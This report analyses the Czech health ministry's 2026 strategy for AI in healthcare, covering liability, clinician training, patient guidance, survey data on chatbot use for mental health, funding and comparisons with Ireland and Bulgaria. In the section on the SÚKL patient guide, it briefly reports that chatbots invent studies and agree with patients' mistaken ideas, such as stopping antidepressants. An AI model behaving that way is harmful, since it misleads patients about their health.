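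Responsibility is harder to assign when a tool is self-learning. Suppose a program for reading X-rays learns from radiologists' corrections, and the radiologists at one hospital often dismiss very small nodules. After a year the program stops marking them, and a patient's cancer goes unnoticed. The maker would blame the hospital's corrections, and the hospital would blame a design that let those corrections change the program in this way. If nobody kept a copy of the program as it was on the day of the examination, both would struggle to prove their claims.

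The new Product Liability Directive partly settles who is liable. A court assessing whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after sale, and a maker that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. However, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can legally become its maker. A hospital that retrains a tool on its own archive could therefore take on a maker's liability, which its insurance may not cover.

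Czech law also has a formal procedure for testing new medical methods, in which the ministry approves a study protocol. A hospital that tested a self-learning tool this way would have a valuable defence, because it could cite the protocol as the standard of care. But Šustek and Šolc found that the ministry had approved only four such projects since 2012, none of which directly involved AI. A simpler precaution is to use tools that stay fixed between updates and to record the version number with every result.

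## Training for clinicians and information for patients

For a clinician, AI literacy means being able to judge an AI output, understand the model's limits and explain both to a patient. In the earlier general practice example, a doctor with this skill would tell a patient the program had flagged that most such alarms are false and that a further scan will show whether this one is, instead of saying that the program had found a tumour.

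Kajzar writes on Root.cz that doctors need to know what data a model was trained on, recognise when it has made something up to fill a gap, and explain to patients why their own AI assistant was wrong. They also need to be ready for the patient's assistant to sometimes be right about something they have missed. In Kajzar's view, doctors do not need to understand how neural networks are built.

### The duty to train staff

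The AI Act has included a duty on AI literacy since February 2025. It originally required makers and users of AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. The digital omnibus softened this in July 2026, and a hospital now has to support its staff's AI literacy but no longer has to ensure a particular level. The law does not prescribe a course, an exam or a number of hours.

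The duty covers every AI tool a hospital gives its staff, including transcription programs and chatbots. A short online course would probably satisfy it, but not the stricter upcoming duty to have competent people oversee high-risk tools.

### What doctors can learn now

The University of Ostrava's medical faculty was the first in the Czech Republic or Slovakia to set up a department of artificial intelligence. Its head, who also chairs ČSAIM, told POSITIV in mid-2026 that AI was not yet a compulsory part of postgraduate medical training and that doctors learned about it mostly on their own initiative. The Institute for Postgraduate Medical Education (IPVZ) has also created an AI department and runs courses for qualified doctors. One course combines AI with digital technologies and virtual reality, according to Gřunděl.

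Students in their final year or in doctoral programmes can attend joint Czech and Slovak seminars, which have basic, advanced and English-language versions. By June 2025 the seminars had involved ten medical faculties, 15 experts and about 230 listeners, or about 23 per faculty. The programme for one afternoon seminar, from the university in Košice (UPJŠ, 2025), allowed 20 minutes for an introduction to AI, 25 for law and 15 for ethics. This is enough to make students aware of the subject, but it probably leaves little time to practise on real outputs. In February 2026 the organisers held a full-day seminar, which students could also follow online.

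Voluntary courses mostly attract doctors who are already interested. General practitioners are harder to reach, and ČSAIM's chair said many of them did not know which tools they could buy. ČSAIM is therefore preparing a half-day seminar with the general practitioners' association in the Moravian-Silesian Region. ČSAIM's chair is also co-writing a book for practices.

A leaflet on the website of the Czech Medical Chamber (Česká lékařská komora) advertises AI training as a way to save health workers time and their employers money. The introductory part of the training covers basic terms, the advantages of AI, types of models and the automation of paperwork. A doctor could learn all of this without getting better at recognising when an AI tool has given a wrong answer.

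### The missing framework of skills

The Czech Republic still lacks a national framework of AI skills, which would let medical faculties, IPVZ and hospitals teach towards the same goals. The published accounts of the strategy do not list the skills or specify whether nurses and radiologists would need different ones. Domácí Politika reported that education is among the topics of the first action plans, so the details may follow in 2027. The memorandum the ministry signed with IPVZ and others in July 2026 also covers the education of health professionals, according to the University of Ostrava.

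A slide that the health ministry published with its survey in February 2026 roughly outlines AI training for doctors. It appears to have medical faculties teach general principles and critical evaluation, specialist training cover the use of AI in a doctor's own field, and lifelong learning cover news of innovations. If the ministry followed this literally, doctors who graduated before the faculties taught AI would hear about new products but never learn to evaluate them. These doctors will make up most of the workforce throughout the strategy's four years.

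A framework should also test skills instead of counting hours. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had 20 hours of AI training, and wrong AI advice still lowered their scores. A course for radiologists could end with a test of 40 images, some with deliberately wrong AI marks, and the teacher could count how many of the wrong marks each radiologist rejects. This exercise would fit the practical workshops that respondents to the ministry's survey preferred.

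### The portal and the patient guide

The ministry launched its portal, whose name means "AI in healthcare", together with the strategy. The portal is meant to help patients understand what AI can do and what its risks are, including those of self-diagnosis, Brejlová reported. It is meant to give health workers professional recommendations and information on training. The portal also hosts the strategy.

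The new portal joins an older website, the national health information portal NZIP. In a post carried by Zdrávko ČR on 1 November 2026, Vojtěch said one reason to develop NZIP further is that more people are using AI for health questions. He wants it to offer clear and professionally checked information on prevention, illness and care in one place. Patients can look up diabetes on NZIP and use the new portal to help them decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer about it.

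The most detailed Czech advice for patients is the guide that SÚKL issued in May 2026 with experts from the ministry, ČSAIM and the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence. In it, SÚKL advises patients to use general chatbots to understand medical texts and prepare for appointments, but not for diagnosis or treatment. It also warns them not to change their medicines without their doctor's agreement or use a chatbot in place of an examination. In an emergency, they should call 155 or 112 and not wait for a chatbot's answer.

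SÚKL also warns that chatbots can invent studies, agree with a patient's mistaken idea, or suggest more examinations than necessary. They cannot take a pulse or hear how someone breathes, and they usually don't know the patient's history. SÚKL says patients may bring a chatbot's answer to their doctor to start a conversation, but should not press for a particular test because the AI recommended it.

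SÚKL tells patients never to enter sensitive information into an ordinary chatbot. It also tells them to remove their name, birth number, date of birth and address, and to take the same care with photographs of medical reports. This is sensible but hard to combine with the advice to use chatbots for summaries, since a medical report without sensitive information would be nearly empty. A patient can reduce the risk by copying out only the unclear paragraph, without the header, but if they are logged in, the company can still tell who is asking.

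For tools that doctors use, the guide suggests asking whether the tool is certified, how it helps this particular patient, and who checks the result. A hospital that can't answer these questions probably should not be using the tool.

The guide has weaknesses too. One of its expert guarantors is Matěj Misař of Carebot, which the guide uses as its example of AI in radiology, though SÚKL adds that the products named are only illustrations. The guide also cites the ministry's survey for the claim that more than 89 percent of radiology departments use AI, but the ministry's slides give 82.9 percent. Its lists of good and bad uses don't include talking to a chatbot about stress or loneliness, which many Czechs do.

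### How Czechs use chatbots for health

*Artificial intelligence and health* (Blahosova, Tercova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Masaryk University, surveyed 4,775 adult internet users in October 2023, with quotas for sex, age, income, region and size of municipality. Only 28 percent had used a chatbot in the past year. Among these users, 48 percent were willing to ask one about healthy eating and 32 percent about a diagnosis, but only about 15 percent trusted AI recommendations on health. The study did not measure how many people had asked about their health, although some mentioned it when describing what they used AI for, including a 27-year-old man who wrote that he used it when he felt lonely.

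By 2026 the use of generative AI for mental health had become a political topic. On 13 October the Government Office and the health ministry held the Prague Forum on AI and Mental Health, with Vojtěch and the prime minister, Andrej Babiš. The government announced in a post, shared by the ministry, that almost a third of adults and about half of young adults had used generative AI for mental health or emotional problems in the previous month.

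In spring 2026 the agency PAQ Research surveyed a representative sample of 1,760 adults, as Brejlová reported in *Třetina dospělých už řešila s AI svou psychickou krizi*. In the previous 30 days, 29.2 percent had used generative AI in connection with their mental health. Among those aged 18 to 34, the share was 51 percent. Users mostly wanted to cope with stress, find information or understand their own difficulties.

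PAQ also asked about possible harm. The table converts its results into numbers of people and shares of all adults, assuming that "users" means the 29.2 percent, or about 514 respondents.

| What happened | Share of users | Respondents | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI instead of professional care, at least sometimes | 30.7% | 158 | 9.0% |
| Put off or did not seek professional help because of AI | 13.4% | 69 | 3.9% |
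| Received advice that contradicted a doctor or therapist | 10.9% | 56 | 3.2% |
| Changed prescribed medication in connection with using AI | 8.4% | 43 | 2.5% |

*Psychologa nahrazuje chatbot. S umělou inteligencí řeší duševní zdraví třetina dospělých Čechů* (Týden.cz, 2026) instead presented the harms as shares of all respondents. That is very unlikely to be right, because it would mean more people had replaced professional care with AI (30.7 percent) than had used AI for their mental health in the past month (29.2 percent). Brejlová's headline makes a similar mistake. It states that a third of adults use AI to deal with a mental health crisis, but her article gives the figure as almost a third of users, or roughly 9 percent of adults.

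The 29.2 percent figure looks high. According to *AI v Česku* (2026), an infographic from the Czech Statistical Office (ČSÚ), 35 percent of people aged 16 to 74 use AI for any purpose. If both figures were correct for the same month, more than four in five AI users would have used it for their mental health. ČSÚ may have collected its data earlier, when fewer people used AI, and PAQ's question was broad enough to include looking up how to sleep better before an exam. If PAQ recruited its respondents online, its sample would also have included too many AI users. The increase since 2023 is probably still real, because Blahosova and colleagues found that only 28 percent of internet users had used a chatbot for anything in a whole year.

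The evidence on children is thinner. Blesk's *Pražské děti hledají pomoc u AI* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 10,000 Prague pupils, which found that one in four turns to AI first with psychological problems. Michal Kalman, who leads the Czech part of an international study of schoolchildren's health, told Brejlová that adolescents who discuss personal matters with AI more often also experience more depression, loneliness and bullying. He stressed that the researchers do not know which causes which. Lonely teenagers may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available, or teenagers may see friends less because a chatbot is easier to talk to.

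### Better-prepared patients and changed medication

A chatbot can make a short appointment more useful by helping the patient prepare. For example, a woman taking an antidepressant might feel sick every morning. A chatbot could correctly tell her that nausea is a common side effect that often passes, and help her write down when it started and what else she takes. Her doctor would then have the relevant facts within a minute and could adjust the dose or change the drug.

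The same correct answer could lead her to stop taking the tablets. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety, and the depression may return weeks later, when she no longer connects it with stopping. SÚKL warns that chatbots tend to agree with users, which makes her more likely to stop if she writes that she thinks she no longer needs the medicine. The benefit therefore depends less on the chatbot's accuracy than on whether she talks to a doctor before acting.

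PAQ's results do not show how often patients skip that step. Some of the 43 people who changed their medication may have asked their doctor first, and some changes may have been improvements. Some of the 69 who put off seeking help or never sought it may have felt better and not needed it. The survey also gives no figure for people whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. But 2.5 percent of Czech adults is roughly 200,000 people, and even if only a quarter of them changed a psychiatric medicine on their own, that would be a serious problem.

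Vojtěch has ruled out banning such use. A ban would be unrealistic and could leave some people with no help at all. Dita Protopopová, the government's commissioner for mental health, said people turn to AI partly because of the shortage of specialists, but also because they find it more anonymous and comfortable.

### Tools that no provider has chosen

Most of the strategy works through healthcare providers, which don't control the chatbots patients use on their phones. Babiš said at the forum that a child who confides in a computer must know that the answer is right. The ministry can't promise that, because it doesn't run the chatbots and they can give different answers to the same question.

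An information portal can reach people who are already wondering whether to trust a chatbot, but it is much less likely to reach someone who opens one at night because it is anonymous and immediate. Protopopová concluded that support for children has to go where they are. For the portal, this could mean short videos on social networks, or pages written so clearly that chatbots with web search find and cite them. Misař suggested putting the patient guide in every doctor's office, which would be cheaper and would also reach older patients.

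Doctors are probably the better way to reach patients in the most dangerous cases. Vojtěch said professionals should ask patients whether they discuss their problems with AI. When renewing a prescription, a doctor could ask, "Have you changed how you take this, perhaps after reading something or asking a chatbot?" Asking takes a few seconds and would help doctors identify some of the patients who changed their medication without telling anyone. It works only if doctors don't scold patients for their answers, so it belongs in the training on AI literacy.

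The state can also try to influence chatbot companies. Petr Winkler, former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said experts were already trying to do this. A change to how a popular chatbot responds when someone mentions stopping an antidepressant would reach far more users than a Czech website, but the companies decide whether to make it, within the limits of EU law.

The ministry is preparing recommendations for the public and professionals on using AI for mental health and recognising risky answers. Protopopová said the project would run until 2028. The National Action Plan for Mental Health 2026–2030 also has a new goal on digital tools, which Úřad vlády České republiky (2026) presented as an example of including AI in a state plan. The goal covers the development and control of new therapeutic tools, so it could eventually lead to tools that are safer for patients than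 a general chatbot. In a government survey of 291 Czech addiction services, only 19 actively used AI and another 90 were considering or planning it.

To find out whether these measures help, the ministry could have PAQ repeat its questions in 2028 and also ask whether people spoke to a doctor before changing their medication. With about 500 users in the sample, a fall from 8.4 to 4.2 percent would probably be detectable, but a fall to 6 percent could easily be chance, so detecting it would require a larger sample.

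## How the strategy was prepared and how it is to be carried out

In June 2025 Gřunděl listed a health AI strategy among the goals for that year, together with a round table, education and work on the AI Act. The ministry presented the strategy almost a year and a half later, in November 2026.

The government had already approved two broader strategies: the national AI strategy in 2024 and the e-health strategy for 2025–2035 in October 2025. The new strategy deals with the overlap between them.

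The ministry also has a committee on AI in healthcare that predates the strategy. When the committee was new, probably in 2024, the e-health group of the minister's Patient Council discussed whom to send to it, according to the ministry's *Jednání pracovní skupiny Pacientské rady pro eHealth*. Patients were therefore meant to have a place on it early on. None of the accounts of the strategy describes what the committee contributed.

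Gřunděl presented the proposal for a separate strategy to the national council for electronic healthcare on 23 October 2025. According to the minutes, Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Zápis z 7. jednání Národní rady elektronického zdravotnictví (NReZ)* (2025), he wanted it to cover three years and to set out a realistic plan for pilots, clinical recommendations and negotiations on payment. The council then discussed adding AI to the list of procedures that insurance pays for. Gřunděl also wanted goals and milestones with a clear timetable, according to his slides in Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Národní rada elektronického zdravotnictví 7. jednání* (2025).

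The finished strategy covers four calendar years, but only 37 months remained when the ministry presented it, which is close to the three years he proposed. It differs more from his proposal in its timetable, because the ministry left the specific tasks and their dates to the action plans.

The proposal also survived a change of government. Vojtěch became minister in December 2025 and within weeks set up the new section for health technologies under Markéta Foldyna Hellová. On 12 March 2026 he told his Scientific Council that the ministry would soon introduce the strategy, according to the minutes (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, 2026). That spring, in reply to an information request, the ministry gave the end of the year as the date, and it kept to that date.

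### Who took part

According to Brejlová, Foldyna Hellová said that 50 experts from healthcare, state administration, universities and patient organisations helped to prepare the strategy. Neither Brejlová nor Domácí Politika names them or gives the number from each group, so their reports do not show how large a share represented patients.

The events around the strategy give a better idea of who had access to the ministry. The table shows which groups had a seat or a formal role.

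| Occasion | Doctors | Patients | Insurers | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National e-health council, October 2025 | Czech Medical Chamber, Czech Medical Association | Patient Council | VZP, association of the other funds | None |
| Launch of the patient guide, May 2026 | ČSAIM, a general practitioner, psychiatrists | National Association of Patient Organisations | None | Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence |
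| Memorandum on AI, July 2026 | Czech Medical Association | None | None | Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Memorandum on assessing innovations, November 2026 | Czech Medical Association | Patient Council, as adviser | VZP, association of the other funds | None |

Doctors had a role every time. The Czech Medical Association had also signed a general memorandum with the ministry in February 2026, which ČLS JEP (2026) described as a regular framework for cooperation. Nurses were less visible, although the survey slides from Ministerstvo zdravotnictví list Petra Krulová of the Czech nurses' association as one of the speakers, and she advises the minister on the powers of health workers other than doctors.

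Foldyna Hellová's description of the 50 experts does not mention industry, but the ministry was also working with the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence. They signed the memorandum of 8 July together with the Czech Medical Association and IPVZ, the institute that trains qualified doctors. The memorandum is meant to help bring certified AI tools into clinical practice, and it also covers international work under the EU4Health programme. Volný, who chairs ČSAIM, told the University of Ostrava that the memorandum builds on the ministry's strategy. He must have been referring to a draft, since the ministry did not present the strategy until November. The Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence was therefore a formal partner while the ministry could still change the text.

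Involving companies is reasonable, because they know what certification costs and why a hospital's software rejects their product. But they also benefit from easy validation and early payment. Insurers, who did not sign the July memorandum, are the most likely to object to both. They had seats on the e-health council, but neither news report mentions them among the experts. Their own memorandum with the ministry dates from November, when the ministry presented the strategy, so they may influence the payment rules mainly through the action plans.

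Several people have more than one role. ČSAIM's invitation to the press conference that introduced the patient guide lists Gřunděl as both a ministry official and the society's secretary. Matěj Misař, who heads Carebot, represented the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence.

Volný has the most roles. He chairs ČSAIM, heads the AI department in Ostrava, led the writing of the strategy's chapter on science and research, and advises the minister. His tasks as an adviser include designing pilot projects, evaluating them afterwards, and coordinating with insurers, hospitals and manufacturers, according to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Seznam poradců ministra zdravotnictví (červen 2026)* (2026). He has disclosed that he also works with Brainomix and Carebot.

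Few Czech doctors have introduced AI in dozens of hospitals, so if the ministry excluded everyone with ties to a manufacturer, it would lose most of its practical knowledge. But someone without such ties should evaluate any pilot of Carebot's or Brainomix's software. The ministry could manage these conflicts of interest with little effort by publishing the interests of everyone who works on an action plan and naming an independent evaluator for each pilot.

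### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2026 | The ministry presents the strategy |
| 24 May 2027 at the latest | First action plans |
| Every year | The ministry reviews the tasks |
| 2028 at the latest | Interim evaluation |
| End of 2029 | The strategy ends |
| 2030 | Final evaluation |

The date in May assumes that the ministry approved the strategy on the day of the presentation. If it approved the strategy on 2 November, for example, the deadline would be 2 May. The deadline would be later only if approval came after the presentation, which is unlikely because Kajzar was already describing the strategy as approved.

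If the ministry uses the full six months, about seven months will be left in 2027 to carry out the first plan. Plans for 2028 and 2029 would follow. The first plan matters most for the AI Act, because hospitals' new duties for high-risk tools begin in August 2028 and hospitals will need guidance well before then.

The interim evaluation will be most useful early in 2028. By then the ministry would have the results of only one short plan, but it could still change the plans covering almost two years. An evaluation in December 2028 would leave one year for changes, with a general election due in autumn 2029. The final evaluation comes after the election and the end of the strategy, so a different minister may receive it, and it can only help with a successor strategy.

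### Owners and indicators

Foldyna Hellová told Domácí Politika that every measure must have someone responsible for it, a deadline and a way of evaluating its benefit. This is a good standard for judging the ministry in May, but it doesn't cover funding or what happens when someone misses a deadline.

Suppose the first action plan includes the task "support the validation of AI tools", with the ministry as owner and 2027 as the deadline. The ministry could hold one seminar and mark the task as complete. A seminar would not be enough if the task required the innovation department to publish, by 31 March 2028, how one chest X-ray program performed on pooled cases from five hospitals, including at least 200 confirmed tumours, and anyone could check whether the department had done so.

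Indicators can also measure the wrong thing. The number of guidelines published is easy to count and fully under the ministry's control, but hospitals may never read them. A better indicator would be the share of providers using clinical AI that have formal rules for it. In the ministry's survey, more than half of the providers using or testing AI had no such rules, which gives a rough baseline. The ministry would need to survey comparable providers again in 2028 to see whether this had changed.

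Advisers can't own tasks because they don't run departments. The minister has two advisers on AI. Volný deals mainly with certified tools, and Aleš Tichopád with health data and with carrying out the parts of the strategy on data, analysis and decision support. Another adviser, Petr Čech, is responsible for making health technology assessment a compulsory filter for innovations. This assessment compares a technology's benefits with its costs before insurers pay for it. The strategy, however, proposes a faster route to payment. The two aims are compatible if provisional payment is the first stage of the assessment, but someone with authority over both will have to write that into the plan.

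### Binding form

The arrangement for the e-health strategy is stronger. All 15 members of the government present on 8 October 2025 voted for the strategy. In resolution 746, they ordered the health minister to set priorities by the end of 2025 and, starting in 2026, to report to the government by 31 July each year on progress towards each goal. The minister therefore has to explain any delays to the rest of the government every year.

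The accounts of the AI strategy mention no such duty. The ministry will review its own tasks, and it is unclear whether it will publish the results. The ministry could add a chapter on AI to the July report on e-health, which would need no new law and very little extra work.

A government resolution binds ministers but not hospitals or insurers. The health minister can order the ministry's own hospitals to follow a common validation procedure. Grants or insurers' contracts could require regional hospitals to follow the same procedure as a condition of payment.

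Even a legal basis, an owner, EU money and a launch date may not be enough to bring a system into use, as electronic referrals show. At a meeting in October 2025, the health ministry planned to launch the referral system on 1 January 2026 and expected widespread use in the second quarter, once software makers had dealt with the code lists and connected existing systems. A year after the meeting, doctors had issued only 2,800 electronic referrals in the pilot. The ministry could build the central service by itself, but doctors could use it comfortably only once their own software worked with it.

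AI tools face a similar obstacle. Petr Foltýn, who chaired the e-health council, told the meeting that seven large teaching hospitals were using information systems more than 20 years old. They include the two largest, Motol in Prague and the University Hospital Brno. All seven need to replace their systems completely, which Foltýn said would be extremely complex and expensive and take many years. The ministry runs the large teaching hospitals, so it has the most authority over the places where new software may be hardest to connect.

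Imaging is the easiest area to start in, because a program that reads scans can often bypass the main hospital system. In the 2025 survey of 33 hospitals, 25.3 percent of the answers on how AI was connected referred to the cloud, 21.7 percent to a direct link to the image archive, and 16.9 percent to AI built into a medical device, according to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví. Tools that check prescriptions or draft notes depend much more on the patient record, so an action plan that set the same deadline for them as for imaging tools would probably miss it for the prescription and note tools.

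### Money

The ministry had no grant programme in spring 2026, and the published accounts of the strategy mention neither a new one nor a budget.

Some of the work needs little money. Writing a guideline mostly takes staff time, and even a shared set of test images would be affordable. If three experts each spent ten minutes per image on 1,000 images, they would need 500 hours in total. At an assumed 1,500 crowns an hour, that comes to 750,000 crowns, about the price of one licence for a year or two at one hospital.

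Other tasks are far more expensive because they require money for licences during pilots, for connecting tools to old systems and for doctors' time in training. The insurers could pay for some of the pilots, but they are unlikely to pay for a hospital's new information system.

The recovery plan paid for much of the recent digitalisation, but the ministry could draw money from it only until the second quarter of 2026, so this funding ended before the ministry presented the AI strategy. To replace it for e-health, the ministry planned to prepare a multi-year investment plan in 2026. That plan could include the data infrastructure that AI needs, but AI pilots and training would still need separate funding.

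The ministry has already tried working on AI with few resources. In 2025 it had an informal AI group that met once a month, ten licences for Microsoft's assistant Copilot and a training pilot for 12 employees. In Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *AI na Ministerstvu zdravotnictví ČR* (2026), its AI coordinator, Simona Moravcová, explained that this could not continue because the work had too few people and too little money, nobody had a formal mandate or clear responsibility, and a handful of employees held most of the knowledge.

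The ministry responded by creating a new post and an official working group. On 9 March 2026 it approved a plan under which each new tool should save a measurable amount of time on routine work within six months. By July it had about 58 active licences and an AI contact person in 28 of its 29 departments. It first asked directors to nominate these people, but that did not work, and the network eventually grew out of a group of volunteers.

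Two of the ministry's first four pilot projects were still in preparation in July, and the other two were awaiting approval. The projects included transcribing meetings and answering questions about internal rules, which are much simpler and less risky than reading scans. Moravcová advises other ministries to involve the data protection officer and the lawyers before a pilot starts. Hospitals would benefit from doing the same, because their contracts with AI suppliers can take a long time.

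The comparison has limits, since a ministry can tell its own employees what software to use, while a strategy for the whole health system relies on thousands of independent providers. That makes the lack of a known budget more worrying, because persuading those providers without funding is slow.

### Ireland and Bulgaria

Few European countries had a strategy of this kind when the Czech ministry started work on its own. The World Health Organization's European office reported in November 2025 that 4 of the 50 countries in its survey had a strategy specifically for AI in health, and 7 more were preparing one. Countries most often named legal uncertainty (86 percent) and cost (78 percent) as obstacles. The Czech ministry plans to address legal uncertainty with guidelines on due care, but it has not yet promised money to cover the cost.

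The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs or funds Ireland's public hospitals, published Ireland's strategy, *AI for Care 2026-2030* (2026), in March 2026, eight months before the Czech one. According to Digital Health's *Ireland publishes national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026), the Irish strategy covers social care as well as healthcare and has four areas: clinical care, operations, research and innovation, and public health. The Czech strategy covers only healthcare, and a different Czech ministry is responsible for social services.

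The Irish and Czech governments describe the role of AI in almost the same way. Ireland wants it to strengthen human relationships rather than replace them, and Vojtěch called it a helper for doctors, not a substitute, in the post carried by Zdrávko ČR.

The Irish and Czech strategies differ more in what they put first. O'Shea (2026) reported in *Ireland’s first national strategy on AI in healthcare* that the Irish priorities include certified AI for radiology and help with planning hospital discharges. Screening tools should shorten the wait for results, and note-taking tools should cut documentation time by up to 40 percent. The Czech ministry's first action plans will instead focus on guidelines, payment rules, education and data.

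A numerical promise is easier to check. Kajzar estimates that doctors spend one to two hours on documentation for every hour with patients, so a 40 percent cut would save 24 to 48 minutes per hour with patients. The promise is weaker because it says "up to" 40 percent, which a tool that saved only 5 percent would still satisfy. But an Irish hospital could at least measure the minutes saved and compare them with the promised figure.

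The Irish approach of choosing uses first also has a risk, because the government may spend years promoting one that disappoints. Starting with procedures can produce excellent rules but very few tools. Procedures are probably still the right start for the Czech Republic, where several insurers and many hospital owners have to agree on them, whereas Ireland's HSE can plan for many hospitals at once. Even so, the first Czech action plan would benefit from testing the procedures on one or two chosen uses. Reading X-rays would be an obvious choice because many Czech hospitals already have experience with it, and 44 providers in the ministry's survey were interested in joining pilots.

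A draft from Bulgaria's health ministry has a very different tone. *Визия за внедряване на изкуствен интелект в здравеопазването* (Vision for Introducing Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare) begins by calling AI a technological "accelerator" that could turn medicine from a mostly reactive system into a preventive one. It mentions AI alongside implanted sensors, virtual reality, bioprinting, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Doctors would continuously follow hundreds of measurements from the body and notice changes long before an illness appeared.

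Some of this may happen, but it would not help a hospital choose an AI tool next year. It also leaves out the problem of false alarms. If a system tracked 200 independent measurements and each gave a false alarm on 1 percent of days, a healthy person would get an average of two false alarms a day. The Czech ministry started with a smaller and more useful problem, the lack of a common way to judge such tools.

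### First reactions

Kajzar gave the most detailed early reaction, on Root.cz. He wrote that he is naturally sceptical of government plans because he has seen dozens of excellent ones diluted on their way through politics. But he found this one "surprisingly sober" by government standards, because it does not present AI as a miracle cure and tries to define what it covers. As a general practitioner, he has great hope that AI can offer a way out of exhausting paperwork.

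His opinion is informed, but he is one doctor, and he also works as a consultant on health data, which has its own area in the strategy. He was also judging the text, and he has seen good plans come to little. That is a reason to wait for the action plans before praising the ministry for more than its realism.

The first news reports include no outside opinions, such as comments from hospitals, insurers, manufacturers or opposition parties. Domácí Politika gives the ministry as its source, and Brejlová quotes only Foldyna Hellová on the strategy.

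Industry clearly has good relations with the minister. On 11 November Zdrávko ČR published the ministry's announcement that Vojtěch had won the healthcare category of the Osobnosti.ai awards. The Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, the ministry's partner in the July memorandum, organises the awards for people who contribute to the development and responsible use of AI. The award is weak evidence of the strategy's quality, because it came from a partner of the ministry and two weeks before the finished strategy was presented.

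At the e-health council in October 2025, Milan Cabrnoch of the Czech Medical Association urged the ministry to explain the European Health Data Space to doctors, to ease their fear of the unknown, and to involve the association in the preparations. A representative of ÚZIS arranged to inform the association's working group that same day. A similarly quick response would help with the AI action plans, especially for general practitioners, who have no IT department to explain the plans.

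Objections may grow stronger once the plans assign work and costs. Private doctors protested against compulsory electronic records when they could calculate what each practice would have to pay, which they cannot yet do for the AI strategy.
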